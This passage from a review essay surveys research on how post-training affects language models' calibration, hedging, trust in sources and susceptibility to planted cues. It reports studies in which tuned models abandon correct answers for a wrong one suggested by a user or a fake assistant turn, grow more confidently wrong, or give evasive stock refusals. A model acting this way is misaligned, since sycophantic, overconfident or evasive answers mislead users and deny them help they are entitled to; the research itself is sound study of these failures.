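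Maczan's experiments give some indirect evidence that the template activates something the tuned weights already contain. He found a direction in the activations associated with disclaimers and shifted the tuned models' activations along it while they answered in plain text. The share of answers with disclaimers rose from 33% to 53% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 52% to 75% in Gemma 2 9B, almost exactly the levels that the template produced. He did not try this on the base models, which might contain a similar direction.

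### The same answer from the user or the assistant

A chat template also labels who is speaking. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether this label affects the model's confidence. They showed a tuned model a question and an answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The answer appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's message.

Models were more confident in an answer when it was in the assistant's turn. The average difference was 15.8 points for the probability of "true", 18.1 for percentages and 26.8 for the scale of phrases. All six models showed the effect with all three methods. It also appeared in maths problems, in questions that invite common misconceptions and in questions without answer options. In GPT-5.2, the only closed model tested, the difference ranged from 7.6 to 22.2 points.

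The extra confidence was mostly undeserved. The researchers asked about each of the four options in turn, and since only one can be right, the four confidence figures should add up to 100%. They added up to between 135% and 243%, depending on the method, when the answers were in the user's message, and to between 198% and 315% when the answers were in the assistant's turn.

The table gives the average calibration errors for the six models on MMLU.

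| How the researchers measured confidence | Base | Tuned, no template | Template, answer from assistant | Template, answer from user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 | 0.190 |
| Percentage | 0.393 | 0.549 | 0.608 | 0.429 |
| Scale of phrases | 0.340 | 0.453 | 0.501 | 0.240 |

Compared with plain text, the template made calibration worse when the answer was in the assistant's turn and better when it was in the user's, so the template had no single effect. Moving the answer from the assistant's turn to the user's changed the error by 10 to 26 points, about as much as tuning did. With the scale of phrases, this move left the tuned models better calibrated than the base models.

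Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an "ownership bias" and suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right. But the researchers, not the models, wrote these answers. They inserted all four letters in turn, including letters the model would never have chosen, so the effect comes from the label on the text. This resembles the source preferences described earlier, with "assistant" as another source that models trust. The wording of the question may also contribute, at least for percentages and phrases, because it asked about "your answer" in the assistant version and "the answer" in the user version.

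The result doesn't fit a common worry about sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. If this tendency had dominated here, the models should have been more confident in the user's answers. But the user in this experiment only supplied an answer, without expressing any belief in it.

### Abandoning a right answer for a planted cue

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, tested how easily a cue in the prompt overrides what a model would otherwise answer. They used pairs of multiple-choice prompts that differed only in a cue pointing to a wrong answer. The cue was sometimes a suggestion from the user, such as "I've grown to believe that C is the answer", and sometimes a fake earlier turn in which the assistant had chosen the wrong letter. Other prompts contained an irrelevant argument,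 an irrelevant but true fact, or worked examples with wrong labels or a misleading pattern.

A flip is a case in which the model answers correctly without the cue but gives the planted answer with it. Each flip rate below is the number of flips divided by the number of cases in which the model either flipped or kept the right answer.

| Model family | Flips, base | Flips, tuned | Flip rate, base | Flip rate, tuned |
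|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 5,953 | 0.3% | 46.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | 5,222 | 1.6% | 31.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | 5,626 | 6.6% | 49.8% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 280 | 7,146 | 7.6% | 64.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,580 | 3,677 | 54.4% | 23.6% |

In four of the five families, the tuned model flipped far more often than the base model. The raw counts exaggerate the difference because the base models gave fewer right answers that could flip. For example, Mistral's flips rose 59-fold, but its flip rate rose less than eightfold.

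Qwen2.5 is the exception, since its base model flipped more than half the time and tuning reduced the rate. Gupta and colleagues note that Qwen's developers used earlier tuned models to filter the pretraining data and to write some of it. The base model may therefore have learned behaviors from tuned models before its own post-training. The paper's comparison can't test this, but the possibility matters for any comparison of base and post-trained models, because a "base" model isn't necessarily free of the effects of post-training.

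The fake assistant turn was a stronger cue than the user's suggestion in every tuned model. The flip rates, calculated from the published counts, were 73% with the fake turn and 34% with the suggestion for Llama, 67% and 37% for Mistral, 38% and 14% for Gemma, 28% and 13% for Qwen, and 99% and 43% for OLMo-2. This fits Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that models have more confidence in text labelled as their own. The two cues also differ in wording, so the speaker label may not explain the whole gap.

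### Were the base models resisting the cues?

Gupta and colleagues gave both versions of a model the same prompts, and used the tuned model's tokenizer, which converts text into tokens, to prepare the base model's prompts. This keeps the input fixed but may have disadvantaged the base models, particularly if the prompts contained chat markup.

The base version of Llama 3.1 8B seems able to answer most MMLU questions but to have had trouble doing so in Gupta and colleagues' format. On their MMLU questions with a suggested answer, the tuned model flipped or kept a right answer in 971 cases, and the base model in only 159. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a much smaller difference between the same two models on MMLU with plain prompts, with accuracies of 68.8% for the tuned model and 62.8% for the base model.

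On one small set of questions, the base versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo-2 each kept 81 right answers and never flipped. Four models with different pretraining would be unlikely to get the same number right if their answers depended on the questions. This would happen if they all gave the same letter every time, and a model that always answers "A" can't flip. The low flip rates for base models may therefore reflect a failure to respond to what the prompts asked as well as resistance to the cues.

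Yao and colleagues' measurements give another reason for doubt. They found that a professor's recommendation already moved base models toward a wrong answer. Post-training left this effect roughly unchanged in Llama 3.1, but that model's flip rate rose from 0.3% to 46.9% in Gupta and colleagues' experiment. In Qwen2.5, Yao and colleagues found that post-training made the professor more influential, while Gupta and colleagues found fewer flips. The Qwen results can both be right, because a flip also depends on how strongly the model favoured its own answer. For example, a shift of 1 unit of log-odds would flip a base model that favours its answer by 0.5 units, but a shift of 3 wouldn't flip a tuned model that favours its answer by 5.

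### Evidence from the activations

Gupta and colleagues also looked for signs of the cues inside the models. For each type of cue, they found a direction by comparing a tuned model's average activations on prompts where it flipped and on prompts where it kept its answer, as Fein and colleagues did for hedging. How far a new prompt's activations lie along this direction can predict whether the model will flip. On datasets not used to find the direction, the average AUC was between 0.69 and 0.82 in the five tuned models (guessing would give 0.5).

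The direction also affected the answers. When the researchers subtracted it from the activations, the tuned models recovered the right answer in 7% to 20% of the cases where they had switched away from it. When they subtracted a random direction instead, the models recovered the right answer in fewer than 5% of those cases.

Most base models flipped too rarely for the same analysis. The researchers therefore gave a base model the prompts on which its tuned version had or had not flipped, and tested whether the base model's activations distinguished the two groups. Differences in question difficulty might also separate the groups, so they repeated the test without the cues. Across the four families other than Qwen, including the cues raised the AUC by only 0.01 to 0.09. They conclude that post-training largely shapes the susceptibility, though a faint version of it exists beforehand.

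This conclusion is weakest for the user's suggestion, the cue closest to ordinary trust in what somebody says. For suggestions, the average AUC was 0.70 in the base models, against 0.54 without the cue and 0.83 in the tuned models. Much of the signal was therefore present after pretraining. For the other cues, the base models' AUC was close to chance. The test also uses a base model's activations to predict what a different model will do, which would weaken the signal even if both models responded to cues.

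### More weight on the text in front of the model

These results could mean that post-training makes a model rely more on its prompt and less on what it learned in pretraining. An assistant needs to do this to follow instructions and use the documents it retrieves, but relying more on the prompt would also make it more vulnerable to misleading suggestions.

An older experiment with search results fits this reading. In *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy*, Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) gave models a question and some Wikipedia passages, and told them to reply "NO-RES" if the passages didn't contain the answer. When given a single passage that lacked the answer, the tuned Llama 2 7B declined about 30% of the time, while the base model rarely did. The base model more often gave the right answer from memory, despite the instruction. Even without the instruction to decline, the tuned model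 drew on memory less often than the base model.

In nearly every comparison, the base models also answered more questions correctly. A user who wants the right answer might therefore prefer the base model, while one who needs every claim to come from the supplied documents might prefer the tuned one.

However, Du and colleagues found that base models generally accepted false statements in a prompt at least as often as tuned models did, and Qwen2.5's flip rate fell after tuning. So post-training can make a model rely more on its prompt, but whether it does depends on the kind of statement, the format and the model family.

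### Which stage of post-training?

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared only base models and finished ones, as did Gupta and colleagues for four of their five model families. Post-training includes fine-tuning on example answers, preference training and sometimes further reinforcement learning, so a difference between the base and finished models can't be attributed to RLHF. A few developers have released the intermediate versions, which suggest that different stages are responsible for different behaviours.

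For planted cues, the largest change came with fine-tuning on example answers, before any preference training. Gupta and colleagues found that OLMo-2's flip rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after this step, though these rates also count cases in which the model switched to some other wrong answer. The direction associated with flipping was already as predictive after fine-tuning as in the final model. Since fine-tuning also teaches a model to answer in the expected format, some of the rise may come from the base model's trouble with the prompts.

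Calibration changed later in the one Mistral 7B lineage that Nakkiran and colleagues examined. The base model and the version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO, which was badly miscalibrated. This agrees with their theory, because fine-tuning on examples uses the same kind of penalty as pretraining, but DPO does not.

The number of confident errors rose at every stage of Tülu 3's training. Huang and colleagues counted 63 in the Llama 3.1 8B base model, 258 after fine-tuning on example answers, 621 after DPO and 852 after reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. Confident correct answers also increased, but more slowly, so the share of answers above the 95% confidence threshold that were wrong rose from 4% to 13%.

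Even these staged comparisons can't isolate the effect of the training method, because each stage changes both the data and the method. They also don't include RLHF in its basic form, since OLMo-2, Tülu 3 and the Mistral line all used DPO for preference training. In the Mistral line that Huang and colleagues tested, the preference labels came from UltraFeedback, an AI-labelled dataset, so the jump in confident errors at the DPO stage isn't evidence about human feedback.

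## Changing the base model, the data or the algorithm one at a time

Training several models that differ in only one respect is a cleaner design than following one model through its training stages. Researchers have varied the base model, the training data and the algorithm in this way, though mostly to study other traits, such as values, reasoning biases and politeness. The more closely those traits resemble trust and hedging, the more these results are likely to apply here.

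### Different base models, the same preference data

Christian and colleagues tested whether two reward models that learn from the same preferences end up with the same values. They gave each reward model a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", had it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, and ranked the tokens by score. They then used psychologists' word lists for two broad kinds of value, agency and communion. Agency is about individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability") and communion is about relationships ("love", "family", "friendship"). The median rank of the words on each list shows which kind of value the reward model favours.

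The researchers began with ten leading public reward models. They scored only the listed words but used 54 versions of the prompt. Models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than models built on Gemma did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the researchers asked for the worst thing. One developer had trained reward models on both bases with the same preference data. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom".

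Public reward models can differ in many ways, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from small instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same preference pairs and training settings for both. The gap between the two narrowed over the first 4,000 of about 9,600 steps, then levelled off without closing.

In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 preference pairs, more data reduced the difference between the Llama and Gemma reward models, but it took roughly 100,000 pairs to remove most of it. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 favoured communion even more than the Gemma one did, and it still differed from the Llama one after 106,000 pairs. A public pair of Llama and Gemma reward models differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. Their training included a term that preserves the base model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its values too.

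By comparison, 500 to 1,000 pairs written to penalise jargon were enough to change how reward models scored it. General preference data probably contain few pairs that bear on whether a model favours freedom or love, so training on them leaves the base model's leaning in place. Its preference among sources could also persist if few pairs in a dataset contain responses that cite different sources.

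### Tracing the difference to the language models

The starting models in this experiment had already been through Meta's and Google's own post-training, which might have caused the difference. Christian and colleagues therefore looked at the probabilities that the language models themselves assigned to the listed words. The pattern was the same in the instruction-tuned and purely pretrained versions, so it existed before any post-training.

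They also turned the formula for ideal training around, so that the log of the ratio between two models' probabilities acts like the reward that would turn one model into the other. In practice, the raw ratio is largest for junk tokens that neither model would ever produce, so they weighted it:

score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p is Gemma's probability for a word and q is Llama's. Suppose Gemma gives a word a probability of 5% and Llama gives it 40%. The score is 0.225 × log 8, or 0.47. A junk token with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million has a much larger ratio but a score of only about 0.000003.

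For the prompt about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" ranked first out of 85,517 tokens, and "Love" ranked second to last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

If one base model tends to state facts flatly and another tends to qualify them, the reward models built on them might also score hedged answers differently, even when trained on identical labels. This experiment did not test hedging, and its one-word answers were too short to include any.

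### When the labels override the base model

A study of a different cue came close to the opposite result. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, put a short statement such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of an answer and checked whether the reward model's preference changed. Since the statement describes the speaker, it is closer to a source label than a word like "freedom" is. The measure is

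win-rate deviation = share of comparisons won by prefix 1 over prefix 2, on the same answer − 0.5

They trained reward models from seven base models on comments from a legal advice forum, treating the comment with more upvotes as the preferred one. The Llama 2 7B reward model scored an answer that began with "I am a woman." above the same answer without that sentence 98.8% of the time, and above the same answer beginning with "I am a man." 90.5% of the time. When only the worse of two answers began with "I am a woman.", the model's accuracy fell 18 percentage points from its usual 79%.

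The direction of the trained models' bias followed the training data, even though the base models had disagreed with each other. When prompted to pick the better response before training, Flan-T5-Large strongly favoured the prefix "I am white." over "I am hispanic.", while Falcon-7B did the reverse. After training on forum data, the models agreed in direction, favouring "woman" over the other gender options and "black" over the other racial ones. Kumar and colleagues left the smallest model, which judged answers poorly, out of this comparison. On Anthropic's preference data, where a language model wrote the answers, the trained models generally preferred no prefix to a gender prefix.

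The content of the comparisons, not their number, is the likelier reason these models converged when those of Christian and colleagues did not. Each forum supplied on the order of 10,000 comparisons, fewer than the smallest run in the other study used. Commenters on an advice forum may often say who they are, and if so, the votes would give the models a clear signal about such statements.

The two studies also measured different things. Reward models that favor the same prefix can still differ in how strongly they favor it. On the legal advice data, the average deviation for the gender prefixes ranged from 0.364 for Falcon to 0.479 for Flan-T5, where 0.5 is the maximum. Kumar and colleagues also asked the untrained models to choose "1" or "2" but used rewards to measure the trained ones, so part of the apparent convergence could come from the change in method.

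They also removed most of the effect on accuracy by changing only the data. They made three copies of each training comparison, added random prefixes to the answers and left the labels unchanged, so that the prefixes no longer predicted the labels. A developer could try randomizing source names in the same way.

### Reward models and their own families

Reward models also tend to favour text from their own model family. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had reward models with different bases rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. To account for differences in answer quality, they compared how highly different reward models ranked the same text. Reward models built on Llama ranked Llama's answers higher than other reward models did, and the same was true of Qwen and Tulu. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it appeared with both preference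 datasets used for training. If one family hedges more than another, a reward model could favour its own family's level of hedging even if no labeller had asked for it.

Malik and colleagues also tested combinations of base models and training data. The table shows how often, in percent, each reward model picked the one correct answer out of four. "Factuality" tests whether the reward model can detect factual errors.

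| Starting point of the reward model | Factuality, Tulu data | Factuality, Skywork data | Maths, Tulu data | Maths, Skywork data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, fine-tuned on examples | 74.3 | 62.9 | 62.3 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after DPO | 72.6 | 63.2 | 63.4 | 57.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 72.4 | 60.2 | 61.7 | 57.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 75.4 | 62.5 | 63.9 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 69.1 | 60.6 | 64.5 | 71.6 |

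Switching datasets changed the factuality score by 8.5 to 12.9 points, while switching the starting model changed it by at most 6.3. For maths, switching the starting model changed the score by up to 13.7 points with the Skywork data and 2.8 with the Tulu data. Malik and colleagues write that the base model "overwhelmingly affects performance" in maths, but in this table that is true only with the Skywork data. Each score is the best of several runs with different settings. The Tulu dataset is also more than three times as large as the Skywork one, so switching datasets changed the amount of data as well.

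They then used some of these reward models to train an assistant with PPO, starting each run from the same Tulu model and using the same prompts. The assistant averaged 54.1 across nine tests of ability before this training, and about 60 after training with reward models built on that same Tulu model. With reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained with the same preference pairs and settings, it reached only 54.5 to 56.4, even though these reward models scored higher on the benchmark.

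Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were built from the same pretrained model, so pretraining can't explain this gap. When a reward model is built from a model that has already been post-trained, that earlier post-training can change what the next assistant learns from the same labels. A comparison of two companies' methods would usually miss this factor, because companies rarely publish which models their reward models started from.

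### Swapping the instruction data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* compares the influence of the base model with that of the fine-tuning data by swapping datasets between two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo's released instruction-tuned version was trained on Tulu-2, a set of dialogues, and T5's on Flan, a collection of more than a thousand language tasks. The researchers fine-tuned each base model on both datasets, a design they call cross-tuning, and repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds, producing 12 models.

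If a model's biases come from the data, models that share a dataset should have similar biases, and if they come from the base model, models that share a base should. The researchers measured 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number shifts a judgement towards it. In one test, the model chooses what share of a budget to allocate, either immediately or after being asked whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the average answers in the two conditions, scaled to run from −1 to 1.

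Each model then has 32 scores, which the researchers treated as its position in a 32-dimensional space. To find out which grouping fits better, they used several measures, including the silhouette score:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is a model's average distance from the others in its group and b is its average distance from the other group. A score of 1 means tight, well-separated groups and 0 means groups that overlap completely. Grouping the models by base gave 0.104, by instruction data 0.028, and at random 0.014. Only the grouping by base was statistically significant. Scoring each test scenario separately gave 0.066 for base and 0.034 for data, both significant.

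The paper concludes that pretraining is the main source of these biases. It is fair to rank pretraining above instruction data, but a silhouette of 0.104 is low. Models with the same base were 1.18 apart on average, compared with 1.33 for models with different bases, a difference of about 11%. Sharing instruction data reduced the distance by about 4%. Most of the distance remained even when models shared a base, and some of it was due to chance. The average of the three seeds correlated with the developers' own tuned version at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

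"Pretraining" is also shorthand here for all the differences between the base models, since OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in the text they learned from. The researchers
trained only a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA, which might leave more of the base model intact than full training does. To check, they looked at versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other people had fully fine-tuned on shared datasets, and these also grouped by base model.

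All of this was supervised fine-tuning on example answers, with no preference labels, reward model or reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether RLHF would override the base model more or less. Anchoring has something in common with following a planted suggestion, since in both cases the prompt contains a cue that shouldn't matter. For source preferences, though, the two Llama 3.1 descendants that Khan and colleagues tested differed markedly despite sharing a base model.

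### The same data with a different algorithm

In the best-known comparison of algorithms, *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the same preference pairs to train Tülu 2 13B, a model already fine-tuned on example answers, with DPO and with PPO. For PPO, they first trained a reward model on those pairs. The table shows the results for truthfulness. The model scored 56.6 before preference training.

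| Preference data | DPO | PPO | Change with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (AI labels) | 69.3 | 71.5 | +2.2 |
| Nectar (AI labels) | 68.1 | 60.1 | −8.0 |
| HH-RLHF (human labels) | 60.0 | 58.0 | −2.0 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 (human labels) | 58.5 | 55.8 | −2.7 |
| StackExchange (votes on a website) | 56.2 | 54.2 | −2.0 |

Ivison and colleagues found that truthfulness was on average 2.5 points lower with PPO than with DPO, although PPO scored 0.7 points higher across all the abilities they tested. Much of the drop comes from the Nectar dataset; without it, the average drop would be 1.1 points. Changing the data made far more difference. The best and worst datasets in the table are 13 points apart with DPO and 17 with PPO. Ivison and colleagues rank the quality of the preference data as most important, followed by the algorithm, the quality of the reward model, and the choice of extra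 prompts for PPO.

The truthfulness score comes from TruthfulQA and counts an answer only if it is both true and informative. An assistant that dodges a question gets no credit, even if it says nothing false. A lower score could therefore mean more false answers or more evasive ones, so it doesn't show whether the model hedges more or less.

Changing the data can mean several things, including changing its quantity. When Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on 500,000 StackExchange pairs instead of about 61,000, truthfulness rose from 56.2 to 67.4, a much larger change than any switch of algorithm produced. Yet tripling the Nectar data did not change the truthfulness score.

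The rule for picking the winning answer also matters. Choosing UltraFeedback's winners by the average of their separate scores, rather than by their overall score, raised truthfulness from 67.6 to 69.3. Both rules picked from the same pool of answers, so only the grading standard changed.

The comparison closest to a direct test of human against AI feedback uses two preference sets from the AlpacaFarm project. The truthfulness score was 56.1 with human labels and 57.7 with GPT-4 labels. The GPT-4 set was twice as large, so even this small difference may not be due to the labeller.

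The algorithm can still matter. In Bereket and Leskovec's experiment, a single division step in GRPO was enough to ruin a model's calibration. An average across five datasets and many abilities can hide such an effect.

### How DPO can enlarge a small imbalance

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, worked out where DPO ends up for any set of pairs, assuming that the chosen and rejected answers are drawn independently:

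P_tuned(answer) ∝ P_start(answer) × (share among chosen answers / share among rejected answers)^(1/β)

In this version, a smaller β gives the data more influence. The formula helps explain a puzzle in the preference data that Zhou and colleagues examined. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones, a difference that looks too small to matter.

If each answer counts as either hedged or not, and the starting model hedges 5% of the time, the formula with β set to 1 gives a tuned model that hedges about 4.5% of the time. With β set to 0.1, one of the values that Ivison and colleagues tried, the ratio of 0.89 is raised to the tenth power, which is 0.31, and the tuned model hedges only about 1.5% of the time. The two cases use the same labels and algorithm and differ only in β. Real training usually stops well short of this ideal endpoint, so these figures illustrate the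 imbalance's possible effect and are not measured results.

Pan and colleagues found that raising the quality of the chosen answers consistently improved the trained model, while the quality of the rejected answers made little difference. Style may behave differently, because in the formula a hedge that is common in rejected answers counts against hedging as much as one that is rare in chosen answers.

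### All three factors in one experiment

In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did eight training runs, covering every combination of two base models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), two datasets (UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF) and two algorithms (DPO and PPO).

The test is about tact. Somebody has baked a cake, the speaker privately gives it between one and five stars, and the model chooses what the speaker would say from eight phrases, such as "not amazing". The researchers then fitted a model of polite speech that psychologists had developed for people:

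P(phrase) ∝ exp(α × utility)

utility = w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × impression

"Information" is how well the listener can infer the true rating from the phrase, and "kindness" is how good a rating the listener would infer. "Impression" is how clearly the phrase conveys the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. The number α sets how consistently the speaker picks the phrase with the highest utility. Researchers can use a language model's choices to estimate the three weights and the balance the model projects, which ranges from 0 (all kindness) to 1 (all information).

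Qwen gave more weight to information than Llama did with both datasets and both algorithms. Training on UltraFeedback raised the weight on information, and training on HH-RLHF raised the weight on kindness, but training on the same data did not make the two base models converge. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training.

For most of the estimates, Murthy and colleagues saw no clear difference between DPO and PPO. The projected balance was an exception. With PPO, all four combinations of model and data ended near 0.7. With DPO, Qwen ended almost at 1 on both datasets, while Llama stayed lower. The base model therefore had a large effect on this measure with DPO but almost none with PPO.

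The algorithm may not explain that result, because every PPO run used the same public reward model, ArmoRM, whichever dataset the run was supposed to test. The dataset's labels entered the PPO runs through an earlier round of fine-tuning on the preferred answers, while the DPO runs also used them for preference training. Switching from DPO to PPO therefore changed the source of the reward too, and a shared reward model is an obvious reason for four models to converge. Murthy and colleagues also trained for only one pass through the data, and ArmoRM had been trained partly on both datasets, which they suggest may have made the algorithms look more alike.

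The speaker in this test knows how bad the cake was, so choosing "not amazing" for a one-star cake softens a judgement, whereas a hedge in a factual answer is supposed to express real doubt. An assistant could therefore become blunter in its judgements without becoming more confident in its factual answers. HH-RLHF puts more emphasis on harmlessness and UltraFeedback on following instructions and telling the truth, so comparing the two datasets also does not isolate the effect of human versus AI labels.

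### How pretraining and tuning can both dominate

The cross-tuning researchers concluded that biases come mainly from pretraining. Gupta and colleagues found that four of five model families became far more susceptible to planted cues after tuning. These findings can both be true, because the cross-tuning researchers studied why tuned models differ from one another, while Gupta and colleagues measured how much tuning changed each model.

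Suppose that one base model hedges half of its answers and another hedges 20%, which are log-odds of 0 and −1.39. If the same training lowers both log-odds by 2, the first assistant hedges 12% of its answers and the second 3%. Anyone who follows either model through training will correctly attribute the whole change to training, and anyone who compares the two finished assistants will correctly attribute the whole difference to the base models, since it is still 1.39 in log-odds.

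The bias scores before cross-tuning show a similar pattern. The tuned models in this table are the developers' original versions. The certainty effect is the tendency to overvalue sure outcomes, and belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable.

| Bias | OLMo, base | OLMo, tuned | T5, base | T5, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
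| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Almost all the base models' scores are close to zero, so tuning produced nearly all of the biases' size. On the certainty effect and on valid arguments, the tuned OLMo model had negative scores and the tuned T5 model had positive ones. When the researchers swapped the datasets, most of the OLMo models still had negative scores on these two biases and most of the T5 models still had positive ones, so the base model largely determined their direction.

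*Planted in Pretraining* explains this with a "latent bias" that pretraining leaves in a model and tuning brings out. But the base models may score near zero only because they don't respond properly to the questions. The same possibility makes Gupta and colleagues' results harder to interpret.

Claims about how training changed one model need a different comparison from claims about why two models differ. "RLHF made this assistant overconfident" is the first kind, and testing it requires comparing the same base model with and without RLHF. "This company's assistant hedges more because of its constitution" is the second kind. The assistants may hedge differently because their base models differ, and a before-and-after test of one assistant can't rule that out.

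## Constitution-based training: the 2022 experiment and today's written specifications

A developer can write in a constitution that a model should admit doubt, then train the model to do so, which is why people expect constitutions to make models more careful about evidence. In RLHF, a labeller's preference for confident answers can enter the training data without anyone having chosen it. But a constitution has the expected effect only if its principles are about evidence and the model that applies them to pairs of answers follows them. The principles in the experiment that introduced constitution-based training were not about evidence, and tests of AI judges give reason to doubt that such models follow the principles they are given.

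### Fewer evasive answers in 2022

Bai and colleagues compared constitution-trained models with two kinds of RLHF model, one trained on human labels for helpfulness alone and the other on labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers conversed with two models at a time and picked the better reply, making 10,274 choices about helpfulness and 8,135 about harmlessness. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, the chess rating system, which is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale.

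The workers found the constitution-trained models significantly more harmless than the RLHF models, with little loss of helpfulness. The RLHF model trained on both kinds of label often gave a stock refusal to sensitive questions. The constitution-trained model was "virtually never evasive" and usually engaged with the question and explained any objection it had.

The constitution-trained model withheld answers less often, so this result doesn't support the claim that a constitution makes a model more cautious. The experiment was about evasive replies, which withhold an answer, rather than hedged replies, which give one and mark it as doubtful. Bai and colleagues did not compare how well the models' hedges matched their mistakes, or which sources the models treated as trustworthy.

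The researchers also found that too much training produced a recognisable tone. Asked whether white people are superior to other races, one constitution-trained model reasonably called the idea "completely false and deeply harmful", but then told the user that they were valued and worthy. Overtrained models could add this kind of reassurance to most replies to hostile prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. The number of principles had no significant effect on how harmless the revised answers were.

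### Why the comparison can't isolate the constitution

All the reinforcement learning runs used the same prompts and settings, but the two models meant to be both helpful and harmless differed in several other ways.

| | RLHF model | Constitution-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point for reinforcement learning | A pretrained model | A model fine-tuned on answers that an RLHF model had written |
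| Who labelled harmlessness | Crowdworkers | A language model applying sixteen principles |
| Form of the harmlessness labels | A choice between two answers | A probability for each answer |
| Who labelled helpfulness | Crowdworkers | Crowdworkers |

The models' starting points alone could explain much of the difference in evasiveness. Bai and colleagues noticed that the revised answers used in the first stage were already rarely evasive, so the constitution-trained model probably began reinforcement learning with few evasive replies. As in the earlier hedging examples, it would then end up less evasive than a model that started with more of them, even under the same reward.

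Anthropic had also changed its guidance to workers between collecting the RLHF model's training labels and evaluating the model. The older labels probably favoured evasion, but the evaluation used a different workforce, who were told to prefer thoughtful replies. A fairer comparison would have included an RLHF model trained on human labels collected under the new instruction. If that model had also stopped evading questions, the improvement would be due to a sentence of guidance, which a developer can put in a labelling manual as easily as in a constitution.

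The constitution-trained model also relied heavily on human feedback. Besides the human helpfulness labels, its first stage used about a million texts written by an RLHF model. If human feedback had taught that model to leave out hedges, the new model would have learned to do the same, and principles about harm gave no reason to put them back.

In samples from their largest model, Bai and colleagues found that the self-critiques from the first stage were often inaccurate or overstated, although the revised answers were generally less harmful than the originals. For large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked almost as well. This kind of training can evidently make answers less harmful without teaching a model to assess claims more accurately.

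Bai and colleagues suggest that developers could use the same method to change a model's writing style, or to train one that "heavily caveats certain categories of advice". On this view, developers could use a constitution to give a model whatever preferences they choose, including a preference for fewer caveats.

### Calibrated labels don't guarantee calibrated answers

In 2022, Bai and colleagues found that the language model that labelled the pairs gave reasonably well-calibrated probabilities to the answers on test questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

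Training on these probabilities worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1. The Bradley–Terry model suggests why. If the label for answer A is a probability y, the reward model fits it best when

reward of A − reward of B = log(y / (1 − y))

A label of 70% corresponds to a gap of 0.85 between the two rewards. No finite gap matches a label of 100%, so training keeps pushing the rewards apart even when the labeller was nearly undecided.

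The researchers also tried letting the labeller reason step by step before choosing. The labeller then usually settled on one answer, with probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the researchers limited every label to between 40% and 60%. A 99% label corresponds to a reward gap of 4.6, while a 60% label corresponds to 0.41. Without the limit, the assistant learned to give more extreme responses. The numerical form of the labels therefore changed the assistant's behaviour even though the principles stayed the same. Two companies with identical constitutions could end up with assistants that differ in tone.

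The labeller's probability is its confidence that one answer is less harmful than another, so its calibration is not about facts. For example, a hedged and an unhedged answer to a question about the height of a mountain are both harmless, so a well-calibrated label for harmlessness would be about 50% whether or not the unhedged answer is correct. The assistant would learn nothing from that pair about when to hedge.

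### Do AI labellers accept hedges?

Replacing human labellers with an AI would remove the human bias against hedges only if the AI didn't have the same bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced a benchmark called EMBER to test this. GPT-4o added a hedge or a strengthener to each of 2,000 answers to factual questions, some right and some wrong, and people checked that the new wording sounded natural. Five language models, given the reference answers, then graded every version as correct or incorrect.

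In a second test, the judges chose between a right and a wrong response to an instruction. This is closer to constitution-based training, in which the labeller also compares two answers. The table shows the percentage of decisions each judge got right. The first two columns of figures cover only right answers, all written by GPT-4.

| Judge | Grading a right answer, plain | Grading a right answer, hedged | Choosing between two, both plain | Choosing between two, right one hedged |
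|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0 | 47.8 | 77.0 | 46.8 |
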